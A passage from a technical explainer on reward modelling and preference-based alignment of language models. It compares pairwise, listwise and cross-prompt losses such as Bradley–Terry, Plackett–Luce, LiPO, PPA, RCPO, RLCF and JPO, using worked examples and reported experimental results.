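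Training on ratings with the wrong level may be no better than ignoring the level. In the experiment with four outputs per prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models after shuffling the average ratings between prompts, which kept the rating differences between a prompt's outputs but made its level meaningless. The larger model's selection then averaged 3.23, the same as when the loss ignored the level, compared with 3.35 when the averages were correct.

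### Strength of preference

The Bradley–Terry model can represent strength of preference, but it relies on disagreement among annotators. The scores of two outputs should differ by 0.04 if 51% of annotators prefer one of them, by 1 if 73% do, and by 4.6 if 99% do. A correction that everybody notices can therefore produce a larger gap than a change that most people care about deeply but some dislike.

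Measuring the share of annotators who prefer an output takes repeated comparisons. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking people to compare their answers. At the time, Chatbot Arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or over 26,000 per model on average. In a typical preference dataset, each output appears in only one comparison. The label is the same whether 51% or 99% of people would have made that choice, so the reward model must estimate the strength of the preference from similar outputs elsewhere in the data.

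A single comparison is also unanimous, and with unanimous labels the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens. The loss is 0.313 at a gap of 1, 0.127 at 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and it never reaches zero. If one annotator in ten had chosen the other output, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of 2.2 and would rise beyond it. With squared error, two outputs rated 5 and 4 should end up one point apart, and training doesn't push them further apart.

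In practice, the reward gaps stay finite because training stops and because the same weights must fit other pairs with conflicting labels. But large gaps remain very uncertain. At a gap of 5, about one annotator in 150 would choose the weaker output, and at a gap of 10, about one in 22,000. Telling these gaps apart reliably would take a huge number of comparisons, and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that the data needed to fit the model can grow exponentially with the largest reward. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare outputs of fairly similar quality.

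*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N* also raises a more basic doubt about whether there is a true numerical reward for the model to recover. If comparisons are the only evidence of what people want, there may be only an ordering of responses.

### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs the right order anyway. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned one. For any two prompt–output pairs, they require:

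(r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)) × (r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)) > 0

*Order consistency* requires that the output with the higher true reward also get the higher learned reward. The learned reward can then stretch or squeeze the true one in any way that preserves the order, and the best of several outputs will still rank first.

This condition also applies when x₁ and x₂ are different prompts, so it is stronger than what ordinary comparisons can ensure. A reward model with an arbitrary offset for each prompt can rank the outputs for each prompt perfectly and still rank outputs from different prompts incorrectly.

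Ranking outputs correctly is also not always enough for reinforcement learning. In the example with four outputs, suppose B's reward rises from 2.0 to 5.0 while the others stay the same. The order doesn't change, but the group's mean rises from 1.3 to 2.05. Output A, with a reward of 1.4, goes from an advantage of 0.2 to one of −0.38, so GRPO now makes A less likely instead of more likely. The argument that the right order is enough is therefore much stronger for picking the best of several outputs than for updating a policy.

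If only order matters, the developer doesn't need the Bradley–Terry loss. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each comparison into two examples, with the preferred output labelled 1 and the rejected one 0. Developers then train an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy loss to predict each label from that output alone, and use its score before the sigmoid as the reward. A classifier that labels both outputs in a pair correctly also orders them correctly, so reducing classification errors reduces ordering errors. Because the classifier takes one output at a time, developers can use standard methods such as decision trees.

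They tested this in more than 12,000 runs with six language models from the Gemma and Llama 3 families, which are now old. Existing reward models served as annotators, and the researchers added errors to 5% to 38% of the labels, with more errors on close pairs. Each newly trained reward model picked the best of 500 outputs to a prompt, and the reward model that had served as annotator scored that output.

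The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models, and their performance fell less as errors increased, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, where the Bradley–Terry models did better. Human preference labels probably contain more errors than that, given how often annotators disagree, but the errors people make may not resemble the simulated ones. Since every choice was between outputs for the same prompt, the experiments couldn't show whether scores were comparable across prompts.

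The classifier's scores probably wouldn't be comparable across prompts. Its loss determines an offset, but when every comparison has one winner and one loser for the same prompt, half the labels for each prompt are 1, however good or bad its outputs are. A score of zero then means roughly average for that prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a similar model, using squared error on the same 1 and 0 labels. Only 13% of the variation in its scores on HelpSteer2 was between prompts, the lowest share among their larger models, yet the HelpSteer outputs it selected averaged 3.05, about the same as the Bradley–Terry model's 3.04.

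## What do rankings of several outputs add to pairs?

A ranking of several outputs shows how each one compares with the others, but like a comparison of two, it doesn't determine the prompt's offset. Developers can train on the ranking by splitting it into pairs or by using a loss that covers the whole list.

### Two losses for one ranking

Suppose an annotator ranks three outputs A, B and C from best to worst, and the model scores them 2, 1 and 0. The ranking splits into three pairs, to which the Bradley–Terry model assigns probabilities of 0.731 (A over B), 0.731 (B over C) and 0.881 (A over C). The losses are 0.313, 0.313 and 0.127, with an average of 0.251.

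The Plackett–Luce model gives the whole ranking one probability. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best output, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking an output is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the outputs still available:

P(A, B, C) = e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486

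Only C is left at the last step, so that choice has a probability of 1. The loss is −log 0.486, or 0.721. With two outputs there is only one real choice, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

If the Plackett–Luce model describes annotators correctly, A finishes above B in 73.1% of rankings, the same share as in direct comparisons. The Plackett–Luce and pairwise losses then lead to the same scores given enough data, but they weight mistakes differently when data is limited. The Plackett–Luce loss includes a full term for the choice between the two worst outputs, even if the annotator hardly thought about it. It also requires a strict order, whereas a pairwise loss can leave out ties.

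### Pairs from one ranking are not independent

Once the annotator has ranked A above B and B above C, it follows that A is above C. Three separate comparisons could form a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. At the scores above, independent comparisons would be circular 12.7% of the time, but a ranking can't be. This is why multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.471 rather than the ranking's actual probability of 0.486.

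The information in the pairs overlaps more as the ranking gets longer. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine outputs carry at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry.

This caused InstructGPT's reward model to overfit when OpenAI trained it. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass was enough for the model to learn peculiarities of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. Each output could appear in up to eight separate updates, so one pass over the pairs was more like several passes over the outputs.

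The researchers instead kept all the pairs from a prompt together as one training example and averaged their losses. The model scored each output only once, which saved computation, and it predicted held-out labels much better. Averaging also meant that a prompt with 36 pairs had no more weight than a prompt with six, so its dependent pairs no longer counted as 36 separate pieces of evidence.

### Giving more weight to the top of the list

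A user usually sees only one output, so ranking the best two outputs in the wrong order matters more than making the same mistake with the worst two. Mistakes near the top also matter more in search engines, since people mostly look at the first few results. Researchers in learning to rank therefore often evaluate rankings with Normalised Discounted Cumulative Gain (NDCG), which gives more weight to the top positions.

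To calculate NDCG, each output needs a quality label ψ between 0 and 1, which gives it a gain of 2^ψ − 1. The DCG of a ranking is the sum of these gains, each divided by log₂(j + 1), where j is the output's position. NDCG is the DCG of the outputs sorted by the model's scores, divided by the DCG of the correct order, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking.

For example, if A, B and C have labels of 1, 0.5 and 0, their gains are 1, 0.414 and 0.

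| Order by the model's scores | DCG | NDCG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C (correct) | 1 + 0.414/1.585 + 0/2 = 1.261 | 1 |
| A, C, B (bottom two swapped) | 1 + 0/1.585 + 0.414/2 = 1.207 | 0.957 |
| B, A, C (top two swapped) | 0.414 + 1/1.585 + 0/2 = 1.045 | 0.829 |

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) brought this idea to language model alignment. Like DPO, it trains the policy directly. It scores an output as s = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π is the policy's probability for the output, π₀ is the output's probability under the model before this training, and β is a constant. A positive score means the output has become more likely.

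LiPO multiplies the ordinary pairwise loss for each pair by the change in discounted cumulative gain (DCG) from swapping the two outputs in the policy's current order. If the current order is A, B, C, the weight is 0.216 for A and B and 0.054 for B and C, so the first pair counts four times as much as the second. The weights change during training as the policy's order changes.

The weights also depend on how far apart the labels are. Liu and colleagues give the example of two lists, one labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Unweighted pairs and the Plackett–Luce model both treat the two lists identically. With LiPO's weights, the top pair in the first list counts about 58 times as much as the top pair in the second.

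The main experiments used T5-large, an old model with 770 million parameters. It wrote eight outputs for each prompt, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences compared every pair. Each output's label was its average probability of winning these comparisons. PaLM 2, a Google language model, then judged the trained policies' outputs against reference answers.

| Loss, with eight outputs per prompt | Win rate, Reddit summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
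| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett–Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO | 68.3% | 47.9% |

The Plackett–Luce loss did no better than pairs. LiPO gained 1.2 points on summaries, about the margin of error, and 3.1 points on dialogue. Human raters favored LiPO's summaries more clearly, choosing them as the best of three 40% of the time, compared with 19% for DPO's and 16% for the Plackett–Luce loss's, but the average quality ratings were close, at 3.80, 3.63 and 3.67 out of 5. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, LiPO's lead over DPO in PaLM 2's judgments was 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogue.

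### Training on NDCG itself

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, train the policy to maximise NDCG instead of using it to weight pairs. They can't do this with exact NDCG, because training relies on finding small changes in the scores that help, and NDCG doesn't change until two outputs swap places.

Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA) replaces the sorted list with a blurred one, in which each output partly occupies every position. If output A scores slightly above output B, A might have a weight of 0.6 in first place and 0.4 in second. The gain at each position is the weighted average of the outputs' gains, so it changes smoothly with the scores. PPA also rescales the weights so that each output's weights add up to one across the positions. Without this rescaling, the win rate on one measure fell from 64.3% to 57.3%.

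Despite the paper's title, the rankings came from a reward model, ArmoRM, which scored each output separately. The dataset had eight outputs per prompt, taken from several models. The table shows how often Qwen2-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters, beat its starting version after training with each loss. A different reward model judged the comparisons in the first results column, and GPT-4 Turbo judged those in the second.

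| Loss | Reward model's judgments | AlpacaEval prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, best against worst (1 pair) | 60.8% | 58.0% |
| DPO, best against each other output (7 pairs) | 60.3% | 58.7% |
| DPO, all pairs (28 pairs) | 63.8% | 57.2% |
| Plackett–Luce | 63.0% | 57.1% |
| LiPO | 62.3% | 58.7% |
| PPA | 64.3% | 61.6% |

PPA beat the all-pairs method by 0.4 points with the reward model as judge and by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, the leads were 1.4 and 1.7 points. In a human evaluation, PPA beat DPO in 55% of comparisons and LiPO in 54%, but there were only 300 comparisons in total across three match-ups, so those results could easily be due to chance.

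It isn't clear that NDCG itself explains the gain. Zhao and colleagues found that the policy tended to get worse as the blurred measure got closer to true NDCG. They suggest that a sharp ranking pushes down good outputs whose labels are only slightly lower than the best one's. Sharp rankings also leave wide ranges of scores where changing a score has no effect, so the policy has little to learn from.

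### Learning from a best choice or a top-k list

An annotator can rank only some of the outputs, for example by picking the best of five or naming the best two in order. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025), accepted at ICLR 2026, proposes a general method for training on such labels called Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO).

RCPO starts with a *choice model*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible choice from a set of outputs. The developer can use any choice model whose probabilities depend on the prompt and the outputs only through one reward per output, provided those rewards can be estimated by making the observed choices as probable as possible. RCPO computes the rewards from the policy, using the same score s as DPO, and training adjusts the policy to make the annotators' choices more probable.

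One suitable model is the multinomial logit, which describes a single step of the Plackett–Luce model. If an annotator picks A, which scores 2, over outputs scoring 1 and 0, the probability of that choice is 0.665 and the loss is −log 0.665. For a top-2 list from five outputs, the developer multiplies the probabilities of the first two steps and stops, so the loss doesn't depend on the order of the other three. With two outputs, the probability of the preferred one is e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)), which equals σ(s₁ − s₂). Its negative logarithm is DPO's loss, so DPO is the special case of RCPO with two outputs and a multinomial logit.

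Tang and Feng also use the Mallows-RMJ model, in which an output's chance of being picked depends on its place in the underlying ranking, not on how far apart the outputs are in quality. Each place further down multiplies that chance by φ, a number between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, the best of three outputs is picked with probability 0.571, the second with 0.286 and the third with 0.143. The method estimates φ separately for each prompt from how certain the language model is about its next words.

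Tang and Feng make this model trainable by replacing its yes-or-no test of each pair's order with a sigmoid. The resulting loss is much less sensitive than DPO's to pairs that the policy gets badly wrong. If the rejected output scores 5 points higher than the preferred one, DPO's loss is about 5 and steep, so training strongly favors reversing the order. The Mallows-RMJ loss, before it is multiplied by the prompt's weight, is 0.993 and almost flat. That could help when the label is wrong, but it would also make the policy slow to correct its own serious errors.

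In the main experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated five outputs for each of about 64,000 prompts, and a Skywork reward model ranked them. GPT-4.1-mini then compared the trained policies' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, and with those of an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. The adjusted win rate corrects for answer length.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted | Arena-Hard | Training time |
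| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, best against worst | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 1.5 hours |
| DPO, all pairs from a top-2 list | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 11.5 hours |
| Multinomial logit, single best | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 3.5 hours |
| Multinomial logit, top 2 | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 3.5 hours |
| Mallows-RMJ, best against worst | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 1.5 hours |
| Mallows-RMJ, top 2 | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 3.5 hours |

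The top-2 version of Mallows-RMJ beat DPO by 12.8 points on AlpacaEval, but by only 0.7 after adjusting for length, so much of the gain seems to come from longer answers. On Arena-Hard it led by 4.6 points, but the lead disappeared when GPT-5-mini was the judge, with 25.8% for Mallows-RMJ and 25.9% for DPO. Results for other policies were also mixed, with a length-adjusted win rate 2.4 points lower than DPO's for Gemma-2-9B and 6.3 points higher for Mistral-7B.

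Longer lists didn't keep improving the win rate. With five outputs, the win rate on AlpacaEval was 53.0% for a top-2 list, 52.6% for a top-3 list and 51.1% for a top-4 list, which amounts to a full ranking. These differences are within the margin of error, but they give no reason to ask annotators to rank the worst outputs.

### More outputs or a better loss?

A groupwise loss is usually trained on more outputs per prompt, so its gain over an ordinary pair could come from the loss or from the extra outputs. Liu and colleagues separated the two by comparing LiPO with DPO on all pairs from the same eight outputs, and LiPO scored about one to three points higher. They also varied the number of outputs on the summarisation task. Most losses, including DPO's, did better with more than two outputs, but only LiPO improved steadily as the lists grew.

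Zhao and colleagues conclude that the number of outputs matters more than the number of comparisons. Averaged over four measures, DPO scored 57.1% with one pair, 58.1% with seven pairs and 58.7% with all 28, so most of the gain came from comparing the best output with more alternatives. In an earlier version of the work, *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) explain that the worst output may be too easy to tell apart from the best. The individual measures don't fit the conclusion very well, though. In the reward model's judgments, seven pairs did no better than one, and all 28 did three points better.

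LiPO's advantage over unweighted pairs also largely disappeared in that study. With Llama 3.1 8B, LiPO was 1.2 points worse than all pairs when scored by the reward model and 0.7 points better on AlpacaEval. PPA's advantage may also shrink when other researchers test it, since each method has done best in its inventors' own experiments.

In Tang and Feng's experiment, most of the 12.8-point gain on AlpacaEval came from switching from DPO to Mallows-RMJ on the same best-and-worst pairs, which added 8.5 points. Moving to a top-2 list added the other 4.3. With the multinomial logit, however, using all five outputs instead of two raised the win rate by 7.8 points, and identifying the second-best output added nothing further.

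Training DPO on all pairs gave them a worse policy than training on one pair, which is surprising given the other two studies. The likely reason is the one OpenAI found with InstructGPT. A top-2 list from five outputs implies seven pairs, and training took almost eight times as long as with one pair, which suggests that each pair was a separate training example. Liu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues instead combined the pairs from a prompt in one loss. A developer who splits rankings into pairs should do the same before concluding that a groupwise loss is better.

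### Can a reward model's ranking add to its scores?

When a reward model scores each output separately, as ArmoRM and Skywork do, ranking the outputs by score adds no information and discards the gaps between scores. Training on a ranking of eight outputs instead of a pair uses more information from the reward model, but it can't correct that model's mistakes.

Ignoring the gaps between labels could still help if those gaps are unreliable, but the evidence is mixed. LiPO did better when its weights used the labels' values than when every pair had the same difference in gain. But Zhao and colleagues found that changing how labels were converted into gains made little difference, as long as the order was right.

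Liu and colleagues also trained a policy to match the labels directly, with squared error, and its win rate on summaries was only 39.9%. This is weak evidence on whether scores are worse than rankings, because the targets were unrealistic. The labels averaged about 0.5, and with a β of 0.05, matching a score of 0.5 requires making an output about 22,000 times as likely as it was before training. No policy can do that for most of the outputs it typically writes, because the probabilities have to add up to one. Subtracting each prompt's average label first would have made the test fairer.

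LiPO's reward model compared outputs two at a time, and each label pooled one output's results against all the others. Unlike a single comparison, this pooling could smooth out inconsistent choices, but it requires 28 different comparisons for eight outputs.

Human rankings could add more, because an annotator who sees several outputs together may notice differences they would miss when scoring each one separately. Liu and colleagues tested this on OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people ranked three outputs per prompt. LiPO beat the best human-ranked output 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.5% for DPO on all pairs and 23.5% for the Plackett–Luce loss. There were only 155 test prompts, so LiPO's lead over DPO is two or three prompts.

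## When should a reward compare different inputs?

Every ranking so far has ordered outputs for a single prompt, but some faults only show up across several prompts. Suppose a search engine returns three news reports about a fall in Philippine share prices. One blames profit-taking, another a weak currency and the third a political dispute. A language model summarises each as "Philippine shares fall".

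Each summary is short and accurate, but the summaries don't help a reader choose between the reports. More labels for one report wouldn't reveal this problem, because annotators could reasonably rank "Philippine shares fall" first among eight summaries of it.

*Unsupervised Large Language Model Alignment for Information Retrieval via Contrastive Feedback* (2023) gives an example in which FLAN-T5, an older Google model, wrote the same summary for three different documents. To address this, Dong, Liu and colleagues propose Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Feedback (RLCF), which is the example of groupwise input in the two-axis classification.

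### How RLCF computes a reward

RLCF starts with one document and retrieves the most similar documents in the collection, which requires no human labelling. A small model called an encoder turns each document into a vector, and the inner product of two vectors measures how similar the two documents are. In the experiments, each group contained 32 documents, the original and its 31 nearest neighbours.

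The policy then writes an output, such as a summary or a search query, for each document in the group. Each prompt contains an instruction and one document, so the policy doesn't have access to the other documents in the group.

Next, the encoder turns the outputs into vectors too, and RLCF ranks the group's documents by their similarity to each output. If output oᵢ captures what is distinctive about document dᵢ, then dᵢ should rank first. The reward is the *group-wise reciprocal rank*:

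GRR(oᵢ) = λ / (number of documents dⱼ in the group with S(oᵢ, dⱼ) ≥ S(oᵢ, dᵢ))

Here S is the similarity and λ is the maximum reward, which Dong and colleagues set to 10. The count includes dᵢ itself, so it is 1 when dᵢ ranks first.

Suppose a group has four reports, and one summary's similarity is 0.62 to its own report and 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40 to the others. Its own report ranks second, so the reward is 10/2 = 5. If the policy rewrites the summary and raises the 0.62 to 0.69, the reward stays at 5. At 0.71, its own report ranks first and the reward rises to the maximum of 10.

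The policy can't get the full reward by writing the same summary for every report. If that summary has similarities of 0.70, 0.62 and 0.55 to three reports, the policy gets 10 for the first, 5 for the second and 3.3 for the third, an average of 6.1. It could get 10 for each report by writing three distinctive summaries.

PPO then updates the policy with this reward:

R = GRR(oᵢ) − β log(π(oᵢ|dᵢ)/π₀(oᵢ|dᵢ))

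As before, π is the policy, π₀ is the model before this training and β is a constant. The second term penalises outputs that have become much more likely than they were under π₀. This penalty is important here because GRR doesn't measure accuracy or readability, so a string of rare names copied from the report might well rank first.

Since the policy summarizes one document at a time, it has to learn what kinds of detail usually set a document apart. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, the trained model's summaries of reports about a fall in Philippine shares also gave the reasons for the fall. But the model would write the same summary of a report no matter which other reports appeared with it in the search results.

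### Several inputs but one output

Ai, Dou and Zhang classify RLCF's computation as groupwise in their text but pointwise in their table. Dong and colleagues' description fits the groupwise classification, since they write that distinctiveness can't be determined unless a response is "compared with responses generated for other documents".

But the formula supports the table. If we replace the summary of a neighbouring report with a better one, the first summary's reward stays at 5, because the formula contains only one output. If we replace the neighbouring report itself and the similarity falls from 0.70 to 0.50, the reward doubles to 10. RLCF's reward is therefore groupwise in inputs and pointwise in outputs.

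Two summaries can be almost identical and still earn 10 each, as long as each is slightly closer to its own report. A reward that compared the summaries directly could penalise the repetition, but it might also encourage needless variation.

### RLCF on three search tasks

Dong and colleagues tested RLCF on summaries and on two ways of using generated queries to improve search. They used models that are now old: FLAN-T5 with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters for English, and BELLE with 7 billion for Chinese.

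The RLCF paper compared RLCF with the original models and with two methods that reward one input at a time, RLAIF and Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation (RLCD). *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2024) creates preference pairs by giving a model one prompt that encourages it to follow a principle and another that encourages the opposite. The two outputs differ more than two ordinary samples would, which makes the preference labels cleaner.

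The main measure for summaries was Rouge-diff, the percentage of a document's distinctive words (those found in none of its neighbours) that the summary contains. RLCF scored significantly higher than both baselines, RLAIF and RLCD, in both languages. But the baselines also raised the score on the English data, from 11.9 to 18.5 with RLAIF and to 19.3 with RLCD, so a reward can make summaries more distinctive without comparing inputs. Some of these gains may come from length, because longer summaries usually contain more of the document's words and Rouge-diff doesn't penalise length.

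Three doctoral students also compared summaries for 200 groups of four similar documents, considering distinctiveness, correctness and concision. They generally preferred RLCF's summaries to the original models' and rated them about as highly as those of GPT-4, a much larger model.

In *document expansion*, the model writes five queries for each document and the search engine adds them to the document's text, so a keyword search can match words the author didn't use. In *data augmentation*, the queries are training examples for a neural search model. The table shows average results for FLAN-T5 with 3 billion parameters. Recall is the share of relevant documents that appear in the top 100 results.

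| Task | Original model | RLAIF | RLCD | RLCF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expansion, shorter documents (NDCG) | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.290 | 0.302 |
| Expansion, longer documents (NDCG) | 0.494 | 0.493 | 0.494 | 0.497 |
| Augmentation, 11 datasets (NDCG) | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.215 | 0.245 |
| Augmentation, 11 datasets (recall) | 0.442 | 0.445 | 0.434 | 0.471 |

Keyword search scored 0.246 on the shorter documents without any added queries, so most of the improvement there came simply from adding queries. RLCF helped most on the three datasets with the most similar documents, where it raised NDCG by 0.009 to 0.019 over the original model's queries. On the other four, the change ranged from −0.005 to 0.006.

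The gains were larger for data augmentation, probably because vague queries are more harmful there. If the query-writing model writes "What is the temperature at 9am?" for one document, the search model learns to treat every other document as a wrong answer, including those that also give the temperature at 9am. The smallest FLAN-T5 often wrote "What is the main idea of this document?", which fits every document in the collection.

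These results don't show how much of the gain came from comparing inputs, because RLCF's reward came from a specialised search encoder and RLAIF's from a language model. Dong and colleagues note that language models were poor judges of distinctiveness. A cleaner test would use the same encoder but reward each output only for its similarity to its own document.

RLCF's feedback was also very fast to compute. A group of 32 documents and 32 outputs involves 1,024 comparisons, but the encoder processes only 64 texts because it can reuse their vectors. This took about 0.002 seconds. A language model judge has to assess every document-output pair, which took 11.3 seconds with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 50.9 seconds with a 7-billion-parameter one. These times don't include generating the 32 outputs.

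### Asking annotators to compare across prompts

Similarity to a document is only a stand-in for quality. Annotators can judge quality across prompts directly, by choosing the output that answers its own prompt better. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) collected such labels for summaries of Reddit posts and for answers to requests for help. They took existing datasets with two outputs per prompt, picked one of the two at random and paired it with an output for a different prompt.

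In one example, a user asks why a dog without fleas keeps scratching, and the model suggests dry skin and a bath. Another user asks for a chili recipe, and the model replies that it has no cooking experience. Each answer had lost to a better answer to its own prompt, so the ordinary labels marked both as rejected. When annotators compared the two with each other, they preferred the answer about the dog because it at least addressed the question.

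Annotators picked a winner in 71% of comparisons between two earlier winners or two earlier losers. Ordinary labels don't rank the outputs in these pairs. When one output had won its original comparison and the other had lost, annotators preferred the earlier loser 19% of the time and called a tie 28% of the time. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues take this as evidence that preferences depend on context. A simpler possible explanation is that the loser of a strong pair can be better than the winner of a weak one, so an annotator who applied one fixed standard would produce the same reversals.

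Human annotators agreed with each other less often when comparing outputs for different prompts. Agreement between two annotators was 69% for summaries of the same post and 62% for summaries of different posts. For dialogue, it was 70.1% with the same prompt and 68.8% with different prompts. The paper's text gives the average agreement across different prompts as 68%, but the two figures in its table average 65.4%, which also fits the table's overall average of 67.5%. Comparing across prompts therefore reduced agreement by about four points on average, mostly on summaries, where the annotator has to read two posts instead of one.

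Human annotators labeled 2,000 comparisons for $720. GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled about 50,000, some within prompts and some across them, for $100. Only the GPT-3.5-Turbo labels were used to train the policies.

### Training a policy on those labels

DPO can't use the new labels as they stand, because its loss assumes that both outputs answer the same prompt. Joint Preference Optimization (JPO) replaces the probability of an output given its prompt with the joint probability of the prompt and the output. If (x₁, y₁) is the preferred prompt and output and (x₂, y₂) the rejected ones, the loss is:

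L = −log σ(β log(π(x₁, y₁)/π₀(x₁, y₁)) − β log(π(x₂, y₂)/π₀(x₂, y₂)))

The joint probability of a prompt and an output is the probability of the prompt multiplied by the probability of the output given the prompt. Each of JPO's two terms is therefore the sum of DPO's usual score, s = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), and a prompt term, t = β log(π(x)/π₀(x)). If both outputs answer the same prompt, the prompt terms cancel and JPO becomes DPO.

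When the prompts differ, the prompt terms t don't cancel, so training can lower the loss without improving the answers. Suppose the preferred output has a score of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.1. If t is zero for both prompts, the margin is 0.2 and the loss is 0.598. If training makes the preferred output's prompt more likely, raising its t to 0.2, the margin doubles to 0.4 and the loss falls to 0.513. The policy has only become better at predicting the user's question.

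Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an older open model. GPT-3.5-Turbo then compared its outputs for 500 new prompts with the reference outputs in each dataset. The baselines included Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single outputs marked good or bad.

| Training | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised training only | 43.8% | 57.4% |
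| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue, but it trained on about twice as many comparisons because it used both the ordinary labels and the new ones. With the same number of comparisons as DPO, half of them across prompts, JPO still reached 71.9% on summaries. With cross-prompt comparisons alone, it reached 71.7%. So the extra data doesn't explain most of the lead over DPO.

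The lead over KTO is less convincing. KTO scored 71.4% on summaries, half a point lower, which is well within the margin of error. It used no cross-prompt labels, and it can learn from a good output to one prompt and a bad output to another without anyone comparing them. On summaries, at least, JPO's advantage over DPO may come more from no longer requiring both outputs to share a prompt than from the new judgements.

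A test on AlpacaEval raises a similar doubt. JPO beat DPO by 1.8 points after adjusting for length, but this time the researchers used no new labels. They paired the winner from one prompt with the loser from another and assumed the winner was better. In their annotation study, annotators had failed to prefer the winner in nearly half of such pairs.

Adding more cross-prompt comparisons also soon stopped helping. On summaries, the win rate rose from 42.4% with 100 comparisons to 71.7% with 9,000, but it changed by less than a percentage point between 4,000 and 9,000.

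### Why pairs from different prompts may be more useful

When a language model answers the same prompt twice, the two outputs are often about equally good, so the annotator's choice is close to a guess. Outputs for different prompts tend to differ more in quality. To test whether this makes their labels more useful for training, Sun and colleagues compared reward models trained on 40,000 same-prompt pairs with others trained on 40,000 pairs drawn at random from across the dataset. The cross-prompt pairs produced better reward models for both datasets, as measured by the same best-of-500 test as before.

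The cross-prompt labels made the reward models better at ranking outputs within a prompt. All 500 candidates were responses to the same prompt, so the improvement can't come from fixing the offset between prompts.

The researchers then varied how much the same-prompt outputs differed. They scored ten outputs for each prompt and paired either the two in the middle or the best and the worst. With the middle pairs, same-prompt labels often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt labels helped a great deal. Most of the advantage of cross-prompt labels disappeared when the best output was paired with the worst. Two randomly chosen outputs to the same prompt had about the same average gap in reward as the middle pairs, so a developer who samples two outputs per prompt will probably get many close pairs.

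The longer version of the work, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), explains the result with a simple model of annotators. An annotator picks the better output with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the absolute difference between the two rewards and β measures the annotator's sensitivity. If β is 1 and the difference between two rewards for the same prompt is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the annotator is right 67.5% of the time.

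If the average reward varies between prompts as much as rewards vary within a prompt, the difference in reward between two outputs for different prompts has a variance of 2, and the annotator is right 72.5% of the time. The paper gives these percentages for the variance of a single output's reward, but they match the variance of the difference. It also proves more generally that cross-prompt labels are at least as accurate on average as same-prompt labels if the rewards for each prompt follow the same symmetric, single-peaked shape and if accuracy rises with the reward gap, but more slowly as the gap grows.

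But an accurate label isn't necessarily informative. As Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, point out, a chess game between a world champion and a beginner tells us little about how good either player is. They measure the usefulness of a comparison by its Fisher information, which indicates how precisely the data can determine a model's weights. In the simplest case, the reward is a single feature multiplied by a weight. The information from one comparison is then d²p(1 − p), where d is the difference in the feature and p is the probability that the output with the higher reward wins. With a weight of 1, this gives:

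| Difference, d | Chance that the better output wins | Information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

The most useful pairs to label are those where one response is the clear favourite but still sometimes loses. Reward models have many features, so Shen and colleagues choose a batch of pairs that together give information about as many features as possible. In experiments with language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, allowing pairs from different prompts made labelling significantly more efficient. Different prompts offer a wider range of features to compare, and choosing pairs carefully avoids wasting labels on pairs with an obvious winner.

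### Harder judgements

Sun and colleagues simulated annotators whose chance of an error depended only on the gap between the two scores, so comparing outputs across prompts was no harder than comparing outputs for the same prompt. A person, however, has to read two prompts, work out what a good answer to each would look like and then decide which output comes closer.

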